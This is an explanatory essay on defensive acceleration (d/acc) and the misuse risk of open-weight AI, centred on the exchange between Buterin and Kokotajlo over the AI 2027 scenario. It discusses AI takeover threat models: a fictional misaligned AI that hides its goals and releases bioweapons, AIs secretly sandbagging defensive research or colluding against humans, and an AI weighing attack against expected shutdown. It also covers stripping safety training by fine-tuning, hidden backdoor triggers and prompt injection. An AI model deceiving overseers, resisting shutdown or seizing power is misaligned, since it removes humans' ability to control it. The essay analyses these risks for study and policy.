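# Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and the misuse risk of open-weight AI

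## What is d/acc, and why do open weights pose a problem for it?

Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and building them in ways that spread power instead of concentrating it. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025).

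Most of d/acc has little to do with artificial intelligence, but its hardest problem involves AI. People who want to spread power do not want the most capable AI to run only on the servers of a few companies, so they tend to favour models that anybody can download and run, which also makes those models available to terrorists.

### Where the idea comes from

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that called for enthusiasm about technology and markets and condemned caution as an ideology of stagnation. Buterin's first essay, a month later, was partly a response. He shared much of the enthusiasm, pointing to a century of rising life expectancy in which even the two world wars show up only as dips, and wrote that delaying technology by a decade does great harm. But he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its pace, and that the pursuit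 of profit alone will not lead it in a good direction. For example, he credited the ozone layer's recovery to the Montreal Protocol, an agreement between governments.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose adherents stress the benefits of technological progress and want them sooner. Buterin sympathised with e/acc on several points, including its adherents' impatience with slow drug approval, and called d/acc a subspecies of it. But while e/acc supporters want acceleration in general, d/acc supporters first ask whether a technology makes it easier to protect people or to attack them. Buterin argued, for example, that welcoming military technology without reservation requires believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

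Buterin was equally uneasy about plans to keep people safe by putting a few of them in charge. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had refused to explain why until employees threatened to resign. Buterin thought this showed the weakness of leaving large decisions to five unaccountable people, even well-intentioned ones.

The "d" stands mainly for "defensive," but also for "decentralized," "democratic" and "differential." "Decentralized" means that protection should not depend on a central authority, which may abuse its power or make mistakes. "Democratic" covers tools that help large groups reach decisions, such as pol.is, a website that finds points of agreement between people who otherwise disagree. "Differential" comes from the older idea of delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it. *Beyond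 Defensive Technology*, a forum essay, traces this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Buterin's version puts more weight on speeding up the protective technologies than on delaying the risky ones.

Buterin connects the first two words by arguing that a technology that makes defense easier also makes decentralized government easier to sustain. Where defense is easy, small and free communities can survive without a strong protector. His standard example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a political system that leaves most power with the cantons. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict followed by rule by the strongest.

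He sorts defensive technology into four kinds, beginning with a division between the physical world and the world of information:

- Physical defense protects people and infrastructure at ordinary scale. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. He thinks such resilient infrastructure underrated by comparison with missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.
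- Biological defense works against disease, whether natural or engineered. Better air filtering in buildings slows any airborne infection, including one that nobody has yet identified.
- Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a digital wallet. Many phones now contain a separate security chip that stays protected even if a hacker takes over the rest of the device.
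- Information defense covers cases where people disagree about who is in the wrong, such as disputes over misinformation. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, favours notes that users from opposing political camps both rate as helpful.

Buterin concedes that technologies cannot be sorted perfectly into those that favour attack and those that favour defence. Nuclear weapons favour attack, while nuclear power favours neither side, though both rest on much the same physics. He compares the difficulty to arguments over what counts as "freedom", where hard cases do not make the word useless. This reply works well for air filters but less well for AI, which is useful for nearly everything.

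Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, read Buterin's essay as a synthesis of ideas that people usually treat as opposed, which neither "stop" nor "go faster" sums up. Buterin made the same point in 2025 by describing what d/acc becomes without each of its parts. He argued that without defense, it becomes a decentralized e/acc, which may prevent a dictatorship but leaves everyone exposed to whoever attacks first. Without decentralization, it becomes safety through central control, and the center may itself be dangerous. Without acceleration, it becomes an attempt to hold technology back, which cannot last because whoever cheats gets ahead.

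By then d/acc had become something of a movement. In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a day of d/acc talks. The summary of Buterin's talk there, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), lists decentralized AI as a theme alongside biological defense and cryptocurrency security. His second essay also answered what he considered the best criticism of the first, which came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these protections, and somebody has to slow down the dangerous work too. Buterin accepted that his 2023 essay had offered no definite plan for that. He proposed legal liability, chiefly for those who use AI to cause harm, and, as a stronger measure, a way for international bodies to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. He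 described both as temporary stopgaps. So d/acc, at least as its founder understands it, is compatible with some restriction.

### Open weights and closed models

Modern AI models are large neural networks. Training a network means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the network produces good answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

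A developer can keep the file or publish it. With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's servers and users send in their requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own or rented machines and change it. (Open weights are not quite the same as open source, which in the stricter sense also includes the code and information about the data behind the model. For the question of misuse the weights matter most.)

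The choice between open and closed weights determines who can step in when something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and screen questions and answers with separate filters. The developer can also keep records, notice that a customer has spent a week asking about nerve agents, and close the account. If testers find a new weakness, the developer can correct the model for every user at once or withdraw it. Determined users do get around these safeguards, nearly all of which depend on requests passing through the developer's machines.

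The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy or stop misuse by closing an account. The copy still tends to refuse harmful requests because training built this into its weights, but its new owner can remove that tendency by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Buterin himself calls this step no more than a "speed-bump".

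Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Once thousands of people hold copies, no authority can collect them all. If researchers discover a month later that the model can help someone cause serious harm, the developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer of a closed model can correct such a mistake, whereas an open model remains a risk for as long as it is worth using.

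The same features attract d/acc writers. The owner of a downloaded model can use it in private, adapt it to local needs and keep using it even if a company or government objects. Buterin's 2025 essay includes a short story set in 2042, in which a new virus reaches a city. The main character has an immune condition and relies on an open-source personal AI assistant that runs locally. It reads data from air sensors and recommends only the safest restaurants and venues. The character does not have to trust a distant company with a record of their health and movements. A closed model could give the same recommendations, but the user would have to rely on its operator's goodwill.

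### Misuse, uplift and the offense-defense balance

People who worry about catastrophes from AI usually fear one of two things, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as humans weaponizing extremely powerful AI and humans losing control of it. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, and the AI does what the person wants. In a loss of control, the AI acts against the people it should serve, and researchers call an AI with such tendencies misaligned. A rogue actor is a criminal, terrorist or other malicious person or small group. States can also misuse AI, but they have their own laboratories, money and experts, and they have more to lose from retaliation.

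Uplift is how much better someone, such as a rogue actor, performs a task with an AI than without it. Suppose 10 in 100 amateurs could complete a laboratory procedure using textbooks and the internet, and 15 in 100 could if they also had an AI. The uplift is five percentage points. An AI can contain a lot of knowledge about a dangerous subject but provide little uplift if that knowledge is easy to find elsewhere or if the hard part is manual skill. The marginal risk of a particular release is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do.

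Uplift goes to defenders too. Knowledge and tools are dual use when they serve both protection and attack. A program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and attackers who exploit them, and research on how a virus spreads can guide a vaccine campaign or a weapon. The offense-defense balance describes which side a technology helps more overall. It can change depending on how many people have the technology, who gets it first and how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. For example, a software flaw that takes a month to repair remains open to attack during that month, even if defenders found it first.

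### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, which they tested in about 25 tabletop exercises. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research and pulls away from competitors that begin three to nine months behind. China steals the weights of one of its models. During 2027 OpenBrain's AI overtakes humans at every task and develops goals of its own, which it conceals. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and returns to a model that people can monitor, and humanity survives, though a small committee holds enormous power. In the other, the company and the government press on because China is close behind, and they deploy the AI throughout the armed forces and the economy. In mid-2030 the AI, now called Consensus-1,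 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered this as one possible future, and added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. The premise of one runaway company has since looked less secure. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and imagines two rivals only a month behind.

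Buterin replied to AI 2027 in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argued that defense becomes hopeless in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so it is risky to treat open models as bad in themselves.

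### Two claims in tension

The first claim is that defenders need capable AI that no central authority controls. If one company or government owns every good model, everyone's protection depends on that owner and its AI remaining trustworthy. Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and serves their interests, and d/acc as a whole aims for protection that does not depend on good people being in charge.

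The second claim is that attackers can download whatever everyone else can. This is already happening on a small scale. One commenter on Kokotajlo's repost, yonathan_arbel, pointed out that users circulate many "uncensored" models from which they have deliberately removed the safety training. *AI 2027* contains a similar worry. OpenBrain's early model could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, and the company reassures the government that the model will refuse. That reassurance would have meant very little if OpenBrain had published the weights, because attackers could have removed the safety training.

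Both claims are plausible, but they are about different dangers. The first mainly responds to concentrated power, whether a misaligned AI or a human ruler holds it, while the second concerns misuse by people without power. Someone who worries only about Consensus-1 has good reason to want strong models widely available, and someone who worries only about a terrorist with a laboratory has good reason to want them restricted. Buterin worries about both. Either danger could involve engineered disease, so better air filtering or faster vaccines would help whichever one is real. This supports d/acc, provided that the filters and vaccines arrive before the weapons.

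The d/acc filter alone does not determine whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Buterin wants tools that by their nature help people build and protect more than they help people destroy. An air filter clearly passes that test, but a general-purpose AI model may pass or fail depending on the task, who else has the model, and how prepared the defenders are. Its developer has to decide before anyone knows which. If Buterin is right that a laptop can do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier, withholding the weights would work only temporarily.

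## Why do d/acc writers want capable AI in many hands?

Buterin makes the case most fully in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Most critics of the AI 2027 scenario had disputed its dates. Buterin also expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he asked instead whether a misaligned AI could kill everyone as easily as the scenario's AI, Consensus-1, does.

### The balance-of-power argument

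Buterin thought *AI 2027* was inconsistent because only the leading AI grows powerful. Even on its path to extinction, cures for cancer and ageing and a way to upload human minds to computers arrive by 2029. Buterin thought a civilisation that could do all that should also be able to protect its cities from a virus. He conceded that many of the protections he had in mind were unrealistic on a short timescale in the world of 2025. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed a world with far greater powers, and he wanted to see what happens when both sides get them.

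Buterin then argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by the same year. A virus would then spread more slowly and somebody would probably detect it early, so the strongest AI would be unlikely to win a sudden and complete victory over humanity. He still expected a biological war with a superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

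He argued that a defense can prevent an attack even if it isn't good enough to win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure should discourage it from attacking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI's present position is worth 80 to it, total control is worth 100, and a failed attack, after which people turn on it, is worth nothing. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of complete success is above 80 percent. Defenses that lower this chance from 99 to 70 percent would deter the AI, even though an attack would still succeed most of the time.

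This reasoning is weak if the AI expects people to switch it off or replace it, because its present position is then worth much less than 80 and a risky attack starts to look attractive. An AI that expects its chances to improve can also wait and attack later.

These steps led Buterin to conclude that defense is hopeless only if there is a runaway leader. He therefore disagrees with people who want a well-intentioned developer with a well-aligned AI to reach superintelligence before anyone else gains dangerous capabilities. If that developer's AI is misaligned, no rival will be strong enough to resist it. Buterin thinks this strategy could easily make people less safe, especially if the leading AI becomes closely tied to the armed forces.

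In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Buterin said that how far a leader pulls ahead depends on how AI capability grows. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every six months, an AI that is six months behind is always half as capable as the leader. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month gap covers six doublings, so the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm, because the first to discover it can use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. His balance of power therefore needs either fairly steady growth or very small gaps between competitors.

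### Three preconditions

Buterin named three conditions that must hold if the protections are to save more than a few enthusiasts:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and the leading AI does not control them all. Buterin thinks this could go either way. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and governments could easily end up depending on a single contractor such as Palantir, an American data company. He would prefer them to combine local and open-source technology.
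- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once. Many security professionals would call this a lost cause, but Buterin believes that in the long run cybersecurity strongly favours defenders, provided that they have bug-finding AIs as well.
- The leading AI does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. A persuasive enough AI could convince the public that protection is unnecessary, or that people who try to protect themselves are criminals.

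Two of these conditions depend directly on who has capable AI. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will find many flaws that nobody has repaired. If only the attacker has a superhuman persuader, people must judge its messages without AI help.

In comments under the essay, which he reposted on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo agreed that the conditions might prevent a single decisive strike, but he did not think they would stop the leading AI from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, he argued, it would still face an enormous army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that Buterin's condition about local authorities was meant to deal with this, since the leading AI would not command every force. But Finnveden doubted that American police forces could compete with the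 national military. He thought it more promising for the government to buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems run different units.

### AI that works for its user

Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices partly so they can resist persuasion. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an AI analyst only slightly less capable. He gave Message Checker as an early example. This Taiwanese app scans messages on the user's own phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

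He admitted that getting everyone to use such tools within the *AI 2027* timeline would be very difficult, but it might be enough to equip important decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. Many of those he has met are already comfortable asking several AIs for advice.

Buterin also supports Public AI, a movement to build AI as a public service, like roads and libraries. He expects it to spread AI capability more widely and give the organisations that run essential infrastructure the tools to act quickly. For instance, if a new model makes it possible to detect unknown viruses in sewage, someone at the water company must have access to a good enough model and be ready to use it.

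Buterin still does not support faster AI development in general. He wrote that he would "definitely not" call faster progress at the frontier good merely because it happens in open source. He thinks superintelligence is less risky if it comes in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. His preferred way to slow it down is a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he warned that exempting the military might make things worse, since he considers military-linked actors the main source of risk. He also favours transparency rules for AI companies. On this view, publishing weights is useful for helping others keep up with the leader, but becomes harmful if it pushes the leader to go faster.

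Buterin has tried to follow his own advice about local AI. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes how he used only models that run on his own machines, as far as he could. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) He mostly used a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, which ran quickly on an expensive laptop. It wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but it kept making mistakes on a harder piece of cryptographic code. Buterin gave up and sent the problem to Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, which solved it immediately. He concluded that local AI was "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he considers most important. It handled translation and summaries well but was much weaker at programming and intellectual work. He wants his local model to send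 the harder tasks to a stronger remote one while revealing as little about him as possible.

That result fits poorly with the 2025 argument, which requires an analyst nearly as capable as the persuader, because the laptop model was much weaker than the best closed models of the time. A company or city could run a larger open model than any laptop can, but someone with only a phone would probably depend on another party's server.

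Running a model at home does not guarantee that it will act in its user's interest either. Buterin noted that developers can train a model with a hidden trigger that makes it serve them instead of its user, and that almost all open models are open-weight but not open-source. A malicious web page or email can also make a model act against its user. He therefore let his own model read his messages but required his confirmation before it wrote to anyone else. He warned that a careless version of the "local open source" future would create many vulnerabilities and maximise the risks from the AI itself.

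### How large a lead is decisive?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Buterin but accepted several points in his essay. He agreed that treating open models as bad in themselves becomes riskier, and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. He also thought a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues had simplified to save words.

However, he thought a world could cure cancer and still be unable to defend itself. He imagined that the leading companies would buy, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028. Nearly all new technology would then come from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and those AIs would share the same misaligned goals. The second-strongest AI that Buterin relies on would either not exist or not be on humanity's side.

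Even if a friendly rival survived, Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too large. The stronger AI might think of an attack the weaker one had not considered, or find a way to sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was speeding up its own development. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he doubted any would. Making an AI trustworthy takes extra time and money, which researchers call the alignment tax. Kokotajlo expected it to set a company back by more than three months, so a company that took enough care would fall too far behind to help.

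Tom Davidson, another commenter on Kokotajlo's repost, thought that defenders would be only slightly behind if they started six months late, because an AI takeover and the defenses against it both require a lot of physical construction, which takes years. He added that Buterin's view should make people much happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and that it is a reason not to merge every AI company into a single national project.

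The two men were thinking of different bottlenecks. If the contest depends on who has better ideas, the leader in the example above could be 64 times as capable after six months of very fast growth. If it depends on factories and installation crews, the same lead amounts to a few months of building. But slow construction can also hurt the defender, because a virus spreads on its own once released, whereas air filters must be installed in millions of buildings. Davidson's point therefore applies better to an attacker who needs an army of robots than to one who needs only a laboratory.

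In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, two rivals are only one month behind the leader. That would satisfy Kokotajlo's condition about timing, but it would not by itself satisfy his condition that one of the rivals be aligned.

### Whose AIs would build the defenses?

In another comment on Kokotajlo's repost, Abram Demski doubted that examining particular attacks could settle anything, because a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any person could. He also pointed out that the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AIs, and that the best AIs belong to a single coalition. If an invention would stop their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

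Davidson replied that this would be risky for the AIs. OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for another 50. If the experts suggest an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back, and the company can train it not to. Davidson did not expect OpenBrain to take this much trouble and was unsure how much the check would help, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

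Kokotajlo answered by comparing a misaligned AI to OpenAI. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders cared greatly about preventing concentrated power, they would be investing in better corporate governance and lobbying to make it mandatory. They are not, but the public does not treat this as proof of bad intent, because people disagree about what the company should do. A misaligned AI could exploit the same kind of disagreement by visibly funding many d/acc projects and leaving out only the ones that would stop it. Finnveden thought the comparison too pessimistic. A few nonprofits have little influence over OpenAI, but the government and most of society acting together would have a lot, and he thought a company's power over its own AIs was closer to the second case. Kokotajlo agreed if the whole company distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who already trusted it and worried more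 about competitors, terrorists and China.

Much depends on whether people are still suspicious of the leading AI when the time comes to build defenses. The best protection against misplaced trust would be a second opinion from an AI with a different origin. But Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

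Buterin (2026) has since described a similar problem in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*. He complained that even open-source models generally learn by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a few other models, and said there may be twenty main models that "really are more like three". He was worried about culture and diversity of thought, not takeover, but his observation supports Demski's objection. If an open model has learned most of its behaviour from a closed one, owning it may give people a cheaper copy of the closed model. The d/acc case for variety therefore needs developers who train models differently as well as many people who can download them.

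### Would rival AIs work together against people?

Finnveden took the objection further in his comments on Kokotajlo's repost. He expected that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. This would defeat the purpose of a balance of power, because the balance would exist only among the AIs.

Davidson asked why AIs planning a coup would side with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI could report the rest. Humans can offer deals openly and back them with courts and contracts, while the AIs would have to break the law and lie, which gives them less reason to trust each other's promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions in which the winners turn on one another after destroying the rule of law. An AI might also accept a fairly small payment if extra resources soon became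 worth little to it.

Finnveden supported offering deals but would not rely on them. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. At some level of capability, people probably could not tell which AI was misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave them in charge. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that ordinary humans cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they could neither enforce it nor check that it was real. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at pursuing useful deals and that humans might not.

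Deals with AIs would presumably work best while the AIs were only somewhat more capable than people and could not communicate freely. Having several independent AIs therefore improves humanity's chances mainly early in the contest, by giving people other AIs to consult and bargain with. This is safer than having a single AI, but much less safe than the phrase "balance of power" suggests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, raised a more practical doubt before he had read Buterin's essay. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. He observed that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led to large investment in preparing defenses in advance. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario showing who builds the defenses and when. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody could build good enough analyst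 tools until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining whoever tried.

### Several developers, or everyone?

A year after the exchange, Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, proposed spreading AI power more widely. Its *AI 2040* describes a future the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's four principles is to diffuse AI broadly, so that several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability. Another is to ban the rapid acceleration that happens when AI automates its own research. The slower pace would keep a few months' lead from becoming overwhelming and give defenders more time.

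Kokotajlo's proposal is close to what Buterin wants, except that the public would not receive the models themselves. Kokotajlo told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check each company's work, and rivals could learn from its methods. Several closed developers that watch one another could provide much of the balance that Buterin argues for. Buterin's other aims, such as a private AI that nobody can withdraw, are a stronger reason to publish the weights.

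The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...* objects that open models are almost absent from *AI 2027*, where the phrase "open source" appears once, in passing. The post notes that open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones when it was written, and that companies such as Meta seemed committed to releasing more. In the scenario's slower ending, an AI in February 2028 can describe how to make mirror life, an artificial organism built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download an AI with the same ability by February 2029. The post also warns that a slowdown could increase the danger from misuse, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligent AI able to police it.

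Kokotajlo answered that a year's lag would make an open model irrelevant during an explosion in AI capability. The leading AIs would have unprecedented powers of surveillance and would probably find any terrorist group that was building a weapon. If an attack did happen, they would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He also doubted that many groups wanted to build such viruses, and said he would be much more concerned if someone could show him ten that wanted to but didn't know how. He was not confident in any of this and encouraged the author to write a competing scenario.

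This answer is hard to reconcile with Buterin's hopes. If a model that is a year behind is too weak to help a terrorist against the leading AI, it is also too weak to help a citizen against it, and if open models are close enough to the frontier to keep a leader in check, they are a worry when criminals use them. In Kokotajlo's version, an army of superintelligences with access to American intelligence data also provides the protection from terrorists, which is the kind of concentrated power that d/acc writers fear. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves the matter open, and treats the concentration of frontier development and the performance of open systems against closed ones as critical uncertainties.

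The debate gives good reasons to avoid a world with one dominant AI, and to want at least one trustworthy competitor close behind the leader. Those reasons do not apply to a rogue actor, because Buterin's deterrent works on an attacker who has a strong position to protect and needs complete victory. A terrorist may have very little to lose. If their present position is worth 5 on the earlier scale instead of 80, an attack with a 6 percent chance of success seems worthwhile. They may not need complete victory either. Many terrorists would consider an engineered disease that killed a hundred thousand people before doctors contained it a success, even though it would be a failure for Consensus-1. Strong AI in other people's hands helps against such a person only if somebody has already used it to detect the plot, or to improve the air filters, vaccines and software that the attack must get past.

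## How do d/acc writers answer the danger from terrorists and rogue actors?

A terrorist with little to lose is hard to deter, so Buterin relies mainly on protections that work whether or not the attacker fears the consequences. He has also proposed a way to halt the largest AI projects in an emergency and liability rules for damage caused by AI. He thinks armies are a bigger danger than terrorists, which affects how much restriction he will accept.

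### Armoring the sheep

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wrote that defense should be more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". That means relying less on finding and stopping dangerous people before they act, and more on changing buildings, software and even immune systems so that an attack does less harm, whoever attempts it.

Buterin was answering a common reaction to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology might let a small group devastate civilisation. People who discuss it often assume that the only remedy is one dominant power that watches everybody. *d/acc* mentions an imagined version in which each person wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin thinks this approach cannot work among rival powers, because each would treat the others' security measures as a threat. A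 powerful AI could also take over such a central system and turn it against people.

A clear advantage of protective technology against terrorists is that nobody has to identify them first. The police have to find one plotter among millions of people, and a downloaded model makes that harder because no company monitors its use.

Several modest protections can also combine into a strong one. Buterin estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and staying home when infected might cut it threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. These effects multiply to an 18-fold reduction. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined an engineered plague that kills 45 percent of those it infects and has an R0 of 18, which means that each case infects 18 other people on average when nobody is immune. An 18-fold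 reduction would bring that number down to 1, where the outbreak stops growing, though it would shrink only below 1. If testing and staying home cut the spread only 1.5-fold, each case would still infect two others, and new cases would double with every round of infection.

Most people therefore have to use the protections. In Buterin's story set in 2042, it is enough for about 60 percent of people to wear a mask when an air monitor detects the virus and stay home when they test positive, because heavy air filtering already prevents much of the spread.

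Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He would also choose body armor over hunting down murderers if both were possible, but he pointed out that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He thought people should decide between the two approaches case by case.

The comparison with body armor is fair for some attacks but misleading for others. Body armor protects one person, who has to wear it all the time. A ventilation system protects everyone in the building, and engineers can copy a software repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. Kokotajlo's point is strongest where nobody knows of a cheap shared protection. Buterin conceded that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. He replied that it is easier to see how people could defend against these,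 and that neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory. However, a terrorist would not need that kind of victory to do serious harm.

The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Buterin asked for protective measures to make up a "larger share" of defense, which leaves room for police work. His objections to worldwide surveillance do not apply to police who investigate a particular person for buying suspicious chemicals.

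The day after he published his notes on Buterin's first essay, Nielsen added one major concern. People have usually learned to govern new dangers, such as acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and they have responded more strongly to worse threats. But he thought there might also be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation, that would be trivial to make, and that nobody yet knows about. He thought the only sensible way to govern such a recipe would be to remain ignorant of it. Nielsen considered d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, and a good start if they do, though one that leaves out how to avoid discovering them.

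Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. Open weights matter more in the second, where one discovery could be enough to cause a catastrophe, because thousands of people could run a model privately and many of them would have a chance to make that discovery. Better defenses would help only if someone had guessed the right kind beforehand.

Nielsen also noticed that defensive technology can give its owner power. For example, a group that controls a vaccine can let people die by withholding it. Buterin tries to avoid this by making defensive technology open as well. In his story set in 2042, anyone can get the instructions for a new vaccine within weeks, and any modern medical facility can make it.

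### Who pays for the armor?

Clean air and secure software resemble public goods in that they benefit many people who never pay for them, so companies tend to supply too little. Nielsen gave the example of the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit. He complained that Buterin's 2023 essay did not specify how to change the market so that such work would be profitable.

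One answer is to help people start companies that sell protection. Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that backs people before they have a company, set up a programme called def/acc to do this. According to 80,000 Hours, founders received a stipend for twelve weeks, after which the firm could invest $250,000. They then had another twelve weeks to prepare to raise money from other investors. This approach works for protections that a customer will buy, such as security software for banks. It works less well for cleaner air in primary schools, because the families who would benefit don't choose the ventilation.

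Buterin turned to public funding for such projects. He wrote in *d/acc* that companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, and that this reduces public trust in them. Yet a project that avoids central control gives up many of the usual ways to make money. He had earlier promoted quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favours projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. In practice, the money often went to the most popular projects, while unglamorous software that the other projects depended on received nothing.

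His newer scheme, deep funding, gives jurors easier questions. People are bad at judging absolute value. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding instead compare two projects at a time and estimate which contributed more to a third, and by how much. Each juror answers only a small random sample of these questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all of them, and the scheme uses the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This could direct money towards neglected work, but somebody still has to provide it.

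The sums needed are not enormous by government standards. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many useful protections against disease would need no coercion and perhaps at most $5 billion of public money, but still were not happening. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (October 2026) reports that he has himself committed $40 million to secure hardware, biological defense and cybersecurity, which is less than one percent of his $5 billion estimate. His plan for dealing with terrorists therefore depends on governments and companies spending money that, by his account, they had not been spending.

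### An emergency brake

Buterin proposes a "soft pause", which would cut the world's computing power to buy time if AI begins to look dangerous. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI chips. The chips would keep running only if they received signatures every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no ties to the military. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

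That feature is meant to stop governments from exempting their own armies. A law that orders companies to shut down can contain exceptions, but under this scheme an exception would have to be built into the hardware, and inspectors could check machines at random. Buterin contrasted this with export controls on chips, which assume that one side is trustworthy. He also criticised the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should win a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. He argued that any limits should apply to everyone equally.

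He would exempt home computers. He aims to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent rather than 100, so that nobody would have to put spy chips in laptops or bully small countries. He expected people to resist extending the scheme to consumer devices because the weekly signature would be a nuisance. He argued that a pause of only one or two years would still be valuable, since a year of "wartime mode" can easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

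The pause would do almost nothing to stop a terrorist who had already downloaded a model, because the model could run on the machines that Buterin exempts. But developers need industrial hardware to train the most capable models, so a pause would delay the next generation of open models and leave more time to install filters and repair software.

A pause would also hurt the defenders. A laboratory designing a vaccine and a company searching its software for flaws would lose most of their computing power, and because the signatures are all-or-nothing, nobody could make an exception for them. A criminal who needs only one machine would still have it. A pause is probably worthwhile against an AI that is escaping human control, since a hundredfold cut in computing power might decide who wins, but it could make a wave of attacks by people with open models worse.

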